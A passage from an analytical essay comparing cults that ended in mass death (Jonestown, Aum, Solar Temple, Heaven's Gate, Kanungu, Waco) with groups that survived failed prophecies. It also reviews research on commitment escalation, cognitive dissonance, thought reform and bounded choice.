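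Many groups survive a failed prophecy, as Heaven's Gate did in 1976, so the failure alone does not explain the deaths at Kanungu. If the leaders killed people to avoid repaying them, the members' norms had escalated to silence, poverty and separation from their families, but not to suicide. Only an inner circle would then have gone as far as killing, as in Aum.

### The four factors compared

These are rough judgments, and those for Kanungu are the least certain because so few members survived. Commitment escalation is the only factor clearly present in every case, including the later Solar Temple deaths.

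| | Isolation | Control of outside information | Commitment escalation | Leader's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakahola | Strong from 2019; weak among those who later went to Kwa Bi Nzaro | Partial: children kept out of school | Strong: parents had lost children | Central, with orders passed through elders |
| Solar Temple | Weak | Weak, though leaders hid the stage effects | Strong: money and years of belief | Central in 1994; absent in 1995 and 1997 |
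| Waco | Partial; near total during the siege | Weak before the siege; the FBI then cut the phone lines | Strong: couples had given up their marriages | Central, though federal agents set the timing |
| Kanungu | Strong | Strong: a rule of silence | Strong: members had sold their property | Central, shared among several leaders |

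## Comparing groups: how rare mass violence is, and what sets the violent ones apart

Every group in the table above ended in mass death, so the table cannot show whether commitment escalates just as much in the many groups that never hurt anyone.

### How few groups kill

Gordon Melton and David Bromley, two American scholars of religion, found some twenty newer religions involved in multiple homicides or suicides in the last years of the twentieth century, according to Kent (2004) in *Scientific Evaluation of the Dangers Posed by Religious Groups*. Bromley (2005), in *New Religious Movements*, puts the number since the 1970s at fewer than two dozen. He also estimates that more than 2,000 religious groups were active in the United States alone, half of them founded since 1960, so the violent groups would be about one in a hundred.

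Both numbers in that fraction are uncertain. Kent objects that Melton and Bromley did not name their twenty groups and that they left out failed attempts, such as shoot-outs and poisonings in which nobody died. Aum's attempt at mass murder in 1990 would not count under their definition. The figure of 2,000 is a bigger problem because it covers one country at one time, while the violent groups come from three decades and probably from several countries. The true rate may therefore be well below one in a hundred. On the other hand, most of the 2,000 presumably ask little of their members. If only one in ten is a high-demand group, and only high-demand groups kill, the rate among those is about one in ten.

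Many features of the violent groups are also common elsewhere. Bromley points out that Seventh-day Adventists and Jehovah's Witnesses expect the end of the world, and that Billy Graham and Martin Luther King were charismatic leaders. Robbins, in *The Second Wave of Jonestown Literature*, notes that the vast majority of authoritarian communes with a charismatic leader never commit mass suicide. Suppose all twenty violent groups had a charismatic leader, and 1,000 of the peaceful ones did too. The chance that a group with such a leader kills would then be about one in fifty, compared with one in a hundred for groups overall. Someone who studied only the twenty violent groups would find a charismatic leader in every one and might conclude that this explained the violence.

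### Communes that asked a lot and lasted

Research comparing more and less demanding groups has mostly studied American communes of the nineteenth century. In *Commitment and Social Organization* (1968), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter argued that a commune needs its members to stay because they have made sacrifices, such as giving up alcohol or sex, and investments, such as handing over their savings. It also needs them to hold together, which they do by renouncing outside ties and by communion, meaning shared work and ritual. Finally, it needs them to obey, which mortification, for example through public confession, and surrender to a higher authority encourage. Communes that endured generally used more of these practices than communes that soon collapsed.

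Kanter counted a commune as successful if it lasted 25 years. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) reviews the objections to her work. Andelson objected that she counted practices without measuring how strictly a commune applied them, and that she coded a commune as celibate if it had ever been so. John Hall, who also wrote about Peoples Temple, reanalysed her data and found two sources of commitment, a shared ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers. Many long-lived communes began as groups of religious migrants from one part of Europe, so they might have held together even without strict rules.

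In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) used the rules and rituals of 83 communes to test the idea that demanding sacrifices from members helps a group cooperate. According to Rubin and colleagues' summary, the demands that did most for survival were hard to fake, such as wearing uniform clothing, abstaining from alcohol, giving up possessions and limiting contact with outsiders. In *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail*, Rees (2009) suggests that such demands suit believers better because members of a secular commune get all their rewards in this life, so those rewards have to outweigh the sacrifices.

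Several of these demands also appear in the histories of Peoples Temple, Aum and Heaven's Gate. But neither study measured violence, and a group's survival is a poor indicator of whether it turns violent. Peoples Temple lasted 22 to 24 years, depending on the founding date used, so it would have narrowly failed Kanter's test. Heaven's Gate lasted 25 years from its founders' first meeting and would have passed. The communes do show that people can live under heavy demands for generations without killing anyone. The Hutterites, who hold their property in common, came to the United States in the nineteenth century, and many of their communities still exist.

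Most present-day communes are unlike closed groups under a charismatic leader. Rubin and colleagues surveyed 215 communes, usually through one representative each. Of those that described how they made decisions, 139 used consensus and only ten followed a sole leader. The survey reached only communities registered with an international directory, and a closed group with something to hide probably would not register. Rubin and colleagues also report that how a community makes decisions matters more to its success than anything else. However, they measured success by asking how satisfied the community was with its decision-making, so this finding is largely circular.

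### Johnson's spiral

In these studies a commune's demands are more or less fixed. *Dilemmas of Charismatic Leadership* (Johnson, 1979) tries to explain why a charismatic leader keeps raising them. It argues that each step the leader takes to secure authority creates a new threat to it. Johnson thinks any leader might make these moves, and that neither the leader nor the followers need be mentally ill for demands to escalate.

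| What the leader does | What the leader gains | The new threat | In Peoples Temple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes members depend on the group for money and friendship | Members find it hard to refuse | They resent their dependence and may resist | Free meals in Indianapolis, then pooled property |
| Recruits more people | Money and influence | Newer members are less attached to the leader | Rapid growth in California |
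| Gives power to trusted aides | Control of a large group | Some members become loyal to the aides | The Planning Commission |
| Befriends powerful outsiders | Respectability | Hostility to society fades, and the leader looks minor beside real politicians | Contact with a governor and a mayor, but only a seat on a housing commission |
| Moves the group somewhere remote | No rival ties or critics | There is no enemy nearby, the work is exhausting and the prophet becomes a farm manager | The move to Guyana |
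| Exaggerates outside dangers and stages rituals of total commitment | Renewed devotion | Members can fake it, so the rituals have to become more overpowering | Suicide rehearsals |

The last row lists what led most directly to the deaths. Johnson supposes that most residents of Jonestown saw the rehearsals as a way to show loyalty and did not expect to die. But the rehearsals made suicide familiar, and people who had already sacrificed so much for the cause could hardly object in principle to sacrificing their lives.

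Johnson wrote within months of the deaths, using news magazines and a hastily published book, and he acknowledges that he fitted his theory to events after the fact. Later evidence supports some of it. Harriet Tropp's memo about the ruined road shows how poorly the role of prophet suited running a farm. But Johnson was wrong to think that moving to Guyana freed the Temple from opposition, since the Concerned Relatives pressed harder than ever. In his account, both growth and isolation threaten a leader, and a tolerant society can be as dangerous as a hostile one, so there is no way out of the spiral. If every charismatic leader faces these dilemmas, most groups ought to end like Jonestown. Johnson knew that they do not, but he did not explain why.

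### When followers start to doubt

Dawson (2009), in *Crises of Charismatic Legitimacy and Violent Behavior in New Religious Movements*, argues that violence becomes more likely when charismatic leaders handle crises of legitimacy badly. All such leaders go through these crises, in which followers doubt their gift. Dawson grants that the violent groups all had powerful leaders, but holds that charismatic authority "is not intrinsically dangerous" (quoted in Walliss, *Charisma, Volatility and Violence*).

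Walliss finds three kinds of such crises in the violent groups: a public rebuff, the exposure of a fraud, and illness. The Solar Temple had all three. Luc Jouret was a popular lecturer until he was caught trying to buy a gun with a silencer in Canada. He received only a $1,000 fine and a year's probation, but the case ruined his reputation and embarrassed members into leaving. On police wiretaps he sounded depressed and eager to leave the world. Late in 1993 a member wrote to Joseph Di Mambro about the faked visions, dreading the thought of having "sincerely prostrated myself in front of an illusion". Di Mambro also had cancer and diabetes. During these years a "transit" became the leaders' main theme.

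Walliss finds illness among the leaders in almost every case he examines, though much of it was imaginary. Jones and Applewhite both believed or claimed that they had cancer, but their autopsies found none. Leaders of peaceful groups also fall ill, and all of them eventually die. Heaven's Gate faced the loss of a leader twice. Nine years passed between Nettles's death and the first known talk of suicide, whereas Applewhite's failing health helped bring on the mass suicide. The difference may be that members still had Applewhite after Nettles died, but believed that nobody could take them to heaven after him. If so, a leader's illness is dangerous mainly when members believe they cannot be saved without the leader.

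Defections also had mixed effects. After eight students left Peoples Temple in 1973, Jones reportedly began to talk of suicide, but Heaven's Gate lost at least half its members in 1976 and the rest kept camping. The violent leaders had more to fear from people who left. Taguchi knew about a death that Aum had hidden, and the man who built the Solar Temple's stage effects could expose Di Mambro. Walliss repeats a witness's story that at Kanungu one follower filled a 96-page exercise book with complaints and pushed it under Credonia Mwerinde's door. Mwerinde reportedly burnt it and had priests write down the names of the discontented. The leaders then called those people to a meeting, and nobody saw them again.

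Broken promises are the weakest of these warning signs. By 1990 Asahara had fewer than two per cent of the 30,000 renunciants he wanted. He also predicted that he would win the most votes in that year's election, but he received only 1,783 of about 500,000. Walliss emphasizes this humiliation, and it can help explain why Aum turned to mass murder. But Asahara's disciples had murdered four people before the election, so it can't explain why the group began to kill.

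Walliss concludes that a crisis of authority was enough to cause violence by itself only at Kanungu and in Heaven's Gate, and that elsewhere it combined with outside opposition. Another problem with Dawson's account is that it becomes true by definition if deaths are the only sign that a leader mishandled a crisis. To test it, researchers would have to define good handling beforehand, and they would need the peaceful groups to do so.

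### Opponents, real and imagined

Hall, Philip Schuyler and Sylvaine Trinh, whose theory Bromley summarises, put more weight on the groups' opponents. They agree that the violent groups had apocalyptic beliefs, a charismatic leader, tight control and isolation, but argue that these traits lead to mass death only through conflict with society. In a "warring apocalypse", the group fights a coalition of opponents, officials and journalists. In a "mystical apocalypse", it tries to escape them through collective suicide.

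The claim that mass death requires serious opposition fits Waco perfectly and Jonestown fairly well. It fits Heaven's Gate and Aum's first murder badly, since neither followed serious opposition. Opposition also doesn't usually lead to violence by the group. Bromley reports numerous cases in which people abducted members of new religions or attacked them with weapons, or in which police provoked them. In virtually all of these cases, the group went to court instead of retaliating.

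Bromley lists the psychiatrist Marc Galanter's four conditions for violence: isolation, a grandiose and paranoid leader, absolute control over members, and government mismanagement, by which Galanter means doing too little rather than too much. Waco does not fit this view, but Aum does, since the police left the Sakamoto murders unsolved for more than five years while the group went on to make nerve gas. Officials can evidently err in either direction, so applying less pressure is no more reliable a rule than applying more.

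In Bromley's theory, either side can start the violence. A conflict begins as latent tension and may become open, then intense. At each stage both sides can fight on, compromise or withdraw, so most disputes end early. In the last stage, each side comes to see the other as dangerous rather than just troublesome. Both become more secretive and more extreme, and anyone who could mediate drops out. At Waco, for example, the FBI's tactical teams gained the upper hand over its negotiators before the final assault. Finally, one side concludes that it cannot coexist with the other and chooses either "exodus", such as collective suicide, or "battle".

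The useful part of Bromley's account is its prediction that losing mediators makes violence more likely, which researchers could check while a dispute is still going on. The rest is hard to refute, because he allows the cause to be internal, external or both. He attributes Heaven's Gate mainly to internal causes, so his stages of mutual escalation explain little of that case.

*Violence and New Religious Movements*, an article on Peoples Temple and Aum, proposes that violence depends on the pressure members perceive, whether or not anyone is applying it. This fits Jones, who treated a lawyer's visit as an invasion. It would also explain why outsiders find violence so hard to foresee, a point that *Violence and new religions* (Cimino, 2002) attributes to Bromley. *Violence and New Religious Movements* admits that nobody can now separate the real from the imagined pressure on people who have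 died. In a closed group, the leader can also create the sense of threat, for example by speaking over a loudspeaker. Perceived pressure then comes largely from the leader's control over outside information, which makes it an internal cause.

### Wessinger's three types

Wessinger (2000), in *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, starts from what members want most, which she calls their "ultimate concern". For Jonestown this was keeping the community together, and for Heaven's Gate it was reaching the Next Level. She then sorts groups that expect a catastrophic end of the world into three types:

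- **Fragile groups** use violence because their goal is failing and they feel persecuted. She puts Peoples Temple, Aum, the Solar Temple and Heaven's Gate here.
- **Assaulted groups** come under attack from outsiders who think them dangerous, as the Branch Davidians did.
- **Revolutionary groups** believe that they must overthrow the government to bring about a perfect world.

Wessinger predicts that believers will turn to violence if persecution makes them despair of their goal. Simpler theories about outside pressure miss that persecution can also make the goal look closer, as the raid at Waco did for the Branch Davidians by seeming to prove Koresh right. She thinks this is how they withstood the siege and why the departure of some members did not endanger the group.

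Wessinger had a chance to apply the idea in 1996, during the FBI's 81-day standoff with the Montana Freemen, an armed group that regarded the federal government as satanic. She and other scholars advised agents to stay patient, use go-betweens who understood the Freemen's beliefs, and offer terms that did not require the group to give up its cause. The Freemen came out believing they were taking their fight to the federal courts, and nobody died. This is encouraging, though Wessinger was judging advice she had helped give. The Freemen also had no single charismatic leader, and the FBI had its own reasons to be careful after Waco.

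The types are less useful for prediction. Wessinger classifies Aum as fragile because its murders protected a goal already in danger, although it was also building weapons to overthrow the Japanese state, which seems to fit her revolutionary type. She allows groups to fit several types or move between them, so much of the sorting happens after the violence. One of her warning signs, that a group stops seeking converts and looks after its own salvation, appeared in Heaven's Gate in 1976, about 21 years before the group's mass suicide and so too early to be of much use.

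She also argues that repeated acts of violence become a kind of ritual, and that participants come to accept more violence each time. In Peoples Temple the acts ranged from boxing matches to drugging people who wanted to leave. She sees the same process among the federal agents at Waco, who crushed the Davidians' cars with tanks, then kept the Davidians awake with floodlights and noise, and finally pumped in gas. If she is right, norms can escalate this way without a charismatic leader or a closed group. But she infers the process from the order of events, and commanders who were running out of patience could have ordered the same steps without any change in what their agents thought acceptable.

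### Two prophecies that failed quietly

In March 1998 reporters gathered in Garland, Texas, to see whether about 150 Taiwanese followers of Chen Tao ("True Way") would kill themselves. Their leader, Hon-Ming Chen, had chosen the town because its name sounded like "God's land". He predicted that God would appear on Channel 18 just after midnight on 25 March, and in person at Chen's house six days later. He also predicted that flying saucers would rescue the faithful from a nuclear war in 1999.

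Wessinger listed ten reasons to worry about Chen Tao and only three reassuring features. The reasons to worry included that Chen thought devils possessed most people in East Asia, that the group had fled to a refuge, and that he had staked his life on an impossible promise. The reassuring features were that members answered questions openly, that their book condemned suicide, and that the television prophecy gave Chen a chance to back down before the more important date.

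When nothing appeared on Channel 18, Chen told reporters to regard the second prophecy as nonsense. On 31 March he told the crowd that God had come, because everyone present was God and could shake hands with themselves. He offered to let his followers stone or crucify him, and they declined. By May about half of the followers had gone back to Taiwan because of visa problems, and the rest had moved with Chen to New York State to wait for the saucers. Bromley later listed the predicted suicide among rumours that came to nothing.

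Chen Tao had ten bad signs and three good ones, which would have put it high on any list of dangerous groups. Wessinger warns against using her signs to predict violence, and the rarity of violence is another reason for caution. Suppose that 20 groups in 2,000 will kill, and that a checklist flags 90% of them and 10% of the others. It will flag 18 groups that will kill and 198 that will not.

The Church Universal and Triumphant, an American group led by Elizabeth Clare Prophet, had invested even more in a prophecy. In the spring of 1990 its members went into underground shelters in Montana because Prophet had warned of nuclear war. They had spent heavily on the shelters, and some had stockpiled guns. No war came, many members left, and the church did not turn to mass violence. Its members' commitment had clearly escalated, as it had among the Taiwanese who moved to Texas and bought houses.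 Escalating commitment is therefore not enough to make a group violent, although it is the one factor present in every violent group.

Outsiders may have helped keep these two groups from going further. The Garland police consulted Lonnie Kliever, a religion scholar who interviewed the believers, and did not overreact. Chen spoke no English, which may have spared him some of the ridicule. Wessinger also saw members of Prophet's church deal openly with reporters and police, but that was in 1993, three years after the failed prophecy. In any case, openness could be a result of peaceful intentions as much as a cause of them.

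Chen's written rule against suicide limited what he could easily ask of his followers. His book taught that devils usually cause suicide and that a person who commits it will repeat it in later lives. Wessinger hoped that if Chen ever proposed suicide, his followers would remind him of what God had told them. Heaven's Gate also published a statement against suicide, but only after redefining the word. Chen claimed to speak for God and might have redefined it too, but not in six days with reporters present.

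Both groups could also survive being wrong. Chen lost some dignity and half his followers, which he could accept. Jones risked arrest if he went home, Asahara had murders to hide, and the leaders at Kanungu faced demands for money that they could not or would not repay. A leader in that position cannot just reinterpret the prophecy and let disappointed members go. Heaven's Gate does not fit this explanation. Applewhite had no murders to hide, he let people leave, and he had survived one failed prophecy by admitting it, yet 38 people chose to die with him.

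## What observers inside groups and former members report

When God did not appear on Channel 18, Hon-Ming Chen told reporters to regard his prophecy as nonsense. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the most famous book on failed prophecy, would lead readers to expect the opposite. In it, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who wrote down messages that she believed came from extraterrestrials. The messages warned of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and promised that flying saucers would rescue believers before it came. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined her group, pretending to believe.

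*When Prophecy Fails* reports that Dorothy Martin's group made little effort to recruit before the date of the predicted flood and turned most reporters away. Members waited at Martin's house through the night of 20 December for a flying saucer, which did not come. Early the next morning, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The group then contacted the press themselves.

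Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that contradict each other or one's own conduct. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy finds it painful to admit that the prophecy was wrong. Winning converts eases the discomfort, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. The book lists five conditions for this reaction. Believers must be deeply convinced, have done things that are hard to undo, and have other believers there to support them. The prediction must be specific, and its failure must be undeniable.

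Members of closed groups often meet two of Festinger's conditions for belief to grow stronger after a failed prediction. They have acted on the belief in ways that are hard to undo, and they have the support of other believers. If Festinger was right, a group under a leader who makes predictions should become more committed each time events prove the leader wrong. His theory became the standard explanation for why believers stay, and some scholars used it to explain how Christianity spread after the crucifixion.

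### What the observers' own notes show

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compares the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time. He finds that the group was recruiting long before the flood was due. In April and May 1954, Martin's extraterrestrials repeatedly told her to spread the news. Her chief followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at a university health centre, and his wife Lillian. Lillian was to send copies of the messages to every flying saucer club she could reach, and Charles was to organise publicity. His August letter went to more than fifty recipients. The book reported that apparently none of them had published it, but a magazine printed it in September.

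Kelly also points out that the book treats two similar visits differently. In early December a cemetery-plot salesman visited Martin's house and spent over an hour hearing about the prophecy. The book mentions this visit in its account of a quiet period. On 18 December an airman visited and listened for an hour and a half, and the book uses his visit to illustrate how much energy the group was now putting into winning converts.

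Riecken's report of "a great deal of proselytizing" on 18 December is some of Kelly's most vivid evidence, but it is less useful than it looks because newspapers had already made the group famous and a first promised pick-up had failed. Festinger could have counted that proselytizing as recruitment after a disappointment. The messages and letters from the spring and summer came before these events, and they are enough to show that recruiting did not start with the failure.

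The observers also interfered far more than they admitted. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that about a third of the group were observers. Members believed Riecken had high spiritual rank, called him Brother Henry and waited for his messages. He wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement. Another observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream about a luminous man who had saved her from a flood, and Martin took Williams's arrival as independent confirmation of her own prophecy.

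Riecken's influence was greatest on the night of the failure. When Martin produced a first message explaining why nobody had come, Riecken mocked it and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with doubt and asked for help, and Laughead replied with a speech saying he had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside, looking ecstatic, and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message saying the flood had been called off.

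Laughead's speech is still striking testimony. He had just lost his job over the prophecy, and he gave his sacrifices as a reason to keep believing, which is very close to what commitment escalation means. But he was trying to comfort Riecken, whom he admired and who had begged him for reassurance, so nobody can tell what he would have said if Riecken had not been there.

The new message did not hold the group together. Marsh Ray, an observer who arrived on Christmas Day, saw no leadership or recruiting. Within weeks Martin had fled the area and the members had scattered. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up. She later gained new followers as Sister Thedra, and in 24 volumes of her teachings she neither defends the prediction nor mentions the message that replaced it.

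Kelly calls Martin's remark a recantation, which seems too strong. Laughead suggested in the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead, and he and Martin both went on studying messages from extraterrestrials, so they had given up one prediction but kept the beliefs that produced it. Disappointment was only part of the reason the group broke up. Martin left because she faced being committed to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting accusations of insanity and trying to keep their children.

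### Replies to Kelly

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment and should have paid more attention to how the Laugheads' and Martin's belief in UFOs deepened. Stone (2009), in *Prophecy and Dissonance*, had earlier objected that scholars judged Festinger's whole theory by whether believers recruited more after a failed prediction. Both criticisms have merit, since a group could become more committed without seeking converts. But a general belief in UFOs was common in these circles before Martin made any prediction, so its survival is weak evidence that the failed prediction strengthened the group's commitment.

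Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who study cognitive dissonance, defend the theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They point out that it never predicted that belief would always intensify or that the effect would last for ever, and that it now rests on thousands of experiments instead of one group in 1954. Their defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory less useful for explaining Jonestown or Aum, because a burst of conviction that fades within weeks cannot drive a process that takes years.

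Kelly's most serious charge is that the psychologists knew their central claims were false. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, objects that Kelly proves the psychologists interfered but offers little evidence of what they knew. The objection seems right for the claim that belief persisted, since they may have sincerely misread the group's excitement over a few days. Their omission of evidence about earlier recruiting is harder to excuse, because it was in their own notes. Festinger also changed the story within a year. The 1956 book counted only eight heavily committed people among 33 who attended meetings in Michigan, but his 1957 book described a group of 25 to 30 who believed completely.

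### Do failed prophecies destroy groups?

Long before Kelly, scholars of religion had rejected the claim about recruiting but kept the idea that groups survive failed predictions. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argues that outsiders overrate the importance of predictions to these groups. Members also share other beliefs, rituals and friendships, which they can fall back on when a predicted date passes. They usually decide that the event did happen, but invisibly. After Christ failed to return on 22 October 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller concluded that he had entered a new part of a heavenly temple on that day. They became the Seventh-day Adventists.

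Melton also describes a Pentecostal group that Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied around 1960. About 135 people went into fallout shelters on 4 July and stayed for 42 days, expecting a nuclear war. When they came out, their leader asked whether they had been victorious, and they shouted that they had. They reread the prophecies, decided that none had predicted an imminent attack, and concluded that God had been testing them. They did not try to recruit more people.

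Lorne Dawson agreed in a 1999 review that many groups survive failed prophecies, but Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that the most common outcome is collapse. Groups that collapse leave nobody to interview, so the published cases overstate survival. Kelly also finds that, of five groups Melton treated as survivors, two fell apart immediately, one lost a great many members and one cannot be traced. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source described it as defunct.

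The argument about missing cases is persuasive, but it cannot show what share of groups collapse after a failed prophecy, because nobody knows how many small groups set a date and then disbanded. UFO clubs of the 1950s often lasted only months even when no prophecy had failed. Kelly also suggests that groups do better if they base predictions on a widely accepted source such as the Bible than if they rely on a leader's private revelations. A leader who claims to hear from God has fewer ways to explain a failed prediction than a Bible reader, who can admit a mistake in arithmetic.

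A group can survive a failed prediction without its norms escalating, for example by asking less of its members. It can also become more extreme as less committed members leave, which seems to have happened in Heaven's Gate after its failed prediction of 1976.

### Twenty dates in Montana

Robert Balch, who had studied Heaven's Gate in 1975, later studied a small Baha'i splinter group in Missoula, Montana, whose prophecies repeatedly failed. Its leader, Leland Jensen, was a chiropractor who founded the group after a revelation in prison, where he was serving a sentence for sexually molesting a fifteen-year-old patient. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) draws on four periods of fieldwork between 1980 and 1996 and 47 formal interviews with members. In that time, Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, set twenty dates for Armageddon or for smaller disasters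 leading up to it.

| | 1980 | 1986 | 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Nuclear war on 29 April | Halley's comet would begin to break up and pelt the Earth on 29 April | Eighteen dates, mostly for a nuclear bomb in New York |
| Preparations | Fallout shelters, stores of food, thousands of leaflets | Hardly any | A few newer members stored survival gear |
| Afterwards | Confusion; recruiting stopped | Life as usual | Little disappointment; recruiting went on but rarely mentioned the dates |

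The first failed prophecy met all five of Festinger's conditions, and Balch and two students spent that night in the shelters. At the next meeting Jensen told everyone to teach as they never had before, but nobody took a book from the large box he had brought for them to hand out. Attendance fell sharply, and the branches in Wyoming and Arkansas broke up. Yet nobody defected for six months, and those who left usually blamed quarrels or points of doctrine. People may have been reluctant to admit that the prophecy had mattered, but Balch and colleagues found no informant who emphasised it.

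Jensen and Chase reacted much as Festinger would have predicted. After each failure they sent out more press releases, some as far as the Vatican, insisting that they had been right. They said that the prediction had come true spiritually, that God had granted a reprieve, or that it had been a test. In October 1994, after many failures, Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record". He and Jensen had publicly staked their reputations on the dates, and their position in the group depended on their ability to read the signs.

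Followers of Jensen and Chase gradually stopped taking their predicted dates seriously. Before the comet was due, some were already saying that God might be testing them again or that Jensen was "only a man". By the 1990s a loyal supporter was telling possible recruits to ignore Chase's predictions, adding that people wished he would stop making them. A former vice-president of the group's council thought members would be shocked if one came true. But hardly anyone seems to have challenged the two men openly, and the group's official language stayed as apocalyptic as ever.

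At Jonestown, too, what members said differed from what they believed, but in Missoula the demands shrank. Jensen had his own shelter dismantled and stopped telling people to build them. By 1990 going along with a prediction required almost nothing of members, so nobody had to choose between obeying and objecting. Members also lived in an ordinary town, where they had work and other concerns to return to the next morning. The case shows that twenty failures in fifteen years need not make a group more extreme, but one group is not enough to show which of these differences mattered most.

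In 1991 Jensen set up a twelve-person council, which passed "laws" on members' conduct and discussed their marriages and gambling. These growing demands had little to do with prophecy. More people then left, partly because they resented the intrusion. The group had fewer than a hundred members by then, and the departures evidently did not lead the council to go further.

### Thought reform and "brainwashing"

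In dissonance theory, believers persuade themselves to stay. By the 1970s many parents of converts believed instead that their children had been brainwashed. The journalist Edward Hunter had popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950, when writing about Communist China.

The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton carried out the most careful early study in Hong Kong in the mid-1950s, interviewing 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through "thought reform". Most of the Westerners had been in prison. Interrogators and cellmates attacked a prisoner's sense of who he was, demanded confessions, and rejected each one as incomplete. Then they offered a little kindness, and the prisoner learned that he could earn more by describing his past in his captors' terms. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) lists eight features of such settings, all of which have parallels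 in the groups described earlier.

| Lifton's term | Meaning | A parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Control of what people hear and say | Jones's loudspeakers |
| Mystical manipulation | Staged events that seem spontaneous or divine | The Solar Temple's visions |
| Demand for purity | Standards nobody can meet, which produce constant guilt | Heaven's Gate's war on human habits |
| Cult of confession | Confession as a duty, even to invented sins | The Temple's signed confessions |
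| Sacred science | A doctrine that is beyond question and supposedly proven | Asahara's stages of liberation |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases that close off thought | *Poa*, "vehicle" |
| Doctrine over person | Members distrust experiences that contradict the teaching | Aum's recordings about doubt |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who deserves to live | Asahara's case for killing opponents |

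The list describes these groups well, but many strict religious orders also have several of its features, which Lifton treated as matters of degree. He also found that most of the Westerners said what their captors wanted while they were in prison, but only a few still held those views long after their release. Captors can make prisoners conform without converting them, and prisoners tend to recover once they hear other opinions.

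Critics of cults applied the theory of thought reform to people who had joined voluntarily. The psychologist Margaret Singer testified in court that groups such as the Unification Church could overwhelm a recruit's free will without force. In 1987 the American Psychological Association rejected a report by a task force Singer led because it lacked scientific rigour, but took no position on the underlying question. In 1990 a federal court in California refused to let Singer testify about thought reform in a fraud case, on the grounds that scientists did not generally accept the theory.

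### Who joins after a workshop

Eileen Barker tested the claim against the Unification Church, the movement of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, whose members the press called Moonies. Unlike Festinger's team, she studied the group openly. She attended its workshops, stayed in its centres, interviewed members and gave questionnaires to people who joined and people who did not. Her book, *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), follows about a thousand people who went to residential workshops in the London area in 1979.

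About eight per cent of those who attended the workshops joined for more than a week, and fewer than four per cent were still members two years later. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar rate in the United States, where nine per cent of 104 workshop guests eventually joined. The fact that so few joined suggests that the workshops could not override people's wills. The people who seemed most vulnerable tended not to join, or left soon after joining, and those who joined were not especially weak or disturbed.

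Eight per cent is still a high joining rate for a weekend workshop, and most of these recruits had not set out to join a new religion. But the guests had chosen to come, so the rate among the general public would be far lower. The workshops seem to have selected people who already found the message attractive. Later departures narrowed the group further, so anyone who met only the long-term members would see very devoted people and might easily overrate the power of the training.

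The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki accepted that figures like these refute brainwashing as an account of recruitment. In the late 1990s he argued that the word should instead describe how some groups make leaving so painful that already committed members stay even when they are unhappy. Barker's figures show that the Unification Church in Britain could not keep most of its new members for two years, but they do not rule out Zablocki's claim for the few who remained. His claim depends on how painful it is to leave, and leaving was far harder at Jonestown than in a London suburb.

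### Bounded choice

Janja Lalich, who studied Heaven's Gate, tries to explain why people stay in high-demand groups without assuming that they have lost the ability to think. She adapted the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people choose sensibly among the few options they can see and assess. In *Bounded Choice* (2004), she argues that the group narrows those options until only the leader's option remains.

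Four things together shape how members act: belief in the leader, belief in a cause that explains everything and requires them to change themselves, formal rules about their time, money and contacts, and members' influence on each other through criticism sessions and the example of people they admire. None of the four has to be extreme. Suppose an exhausted member wonders whether the work is pointless. She has learned from the cause that tiredness is a weakness she must overcome, the rules leave her no evening to think it over, and her friends have all confessed to the same weakness and felt better. Given what she believes and whom she can ask, working harder is the sensible thing to do.

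This theory explains Edith Roller at Jonestown or a Heaven's Gate veteran better than one in which a technique stops people from thinking. It also explains why intelligence doesn't protect people, since clever members reason well from premises they no longer examine. It accounts for escalation because each accepted demand changes those premises. For example, someone who has given up her family for the cause will judge the next request as a person with no family to go back to.

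Lalich spent about ten years in the Democratic Workers Party, a small Marxist group in San Francisco and the other case in her book. Its leader, Marlene Dixon, was a former sociology professor. Members worked extremely long hours, handed over most of their income and criticised each other at length, although the party was secular and its members lived in a large city. In late 1985, while Dixon was abroad, senior members began to tell each other what they really thought. Within weeks, the members voted to expel her and dissolve the party.

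That ending suggests that the party held together in large part because members didn't know that others also had doubts. This is hard to reconcile with Lalich's description of members who can no longer imagine a life outside, because they evidently could once others spoke up. Her theory is also hard to test, because it can explain staying as the result of bounded choice and leaving as a sign that the bounds had weakened. To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to measure how many alternatives members can see before any of them decides whether to leave.

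### Asking people who have left

Questionnaires come closest to such a measurement, and they nearly always go to former members. William Chambers, Michael Langone and colleagues developed the Group Psychological Abuse Scale in 1994 from the answers of 308 former members of 101 groups. Respondents rate how well 28 statements describe their old group. The statements fall into four clusters: compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. Scoring the clusters separately helps in comparing groups labelled "cults", because a group may score high on compliance and low on exploitation.

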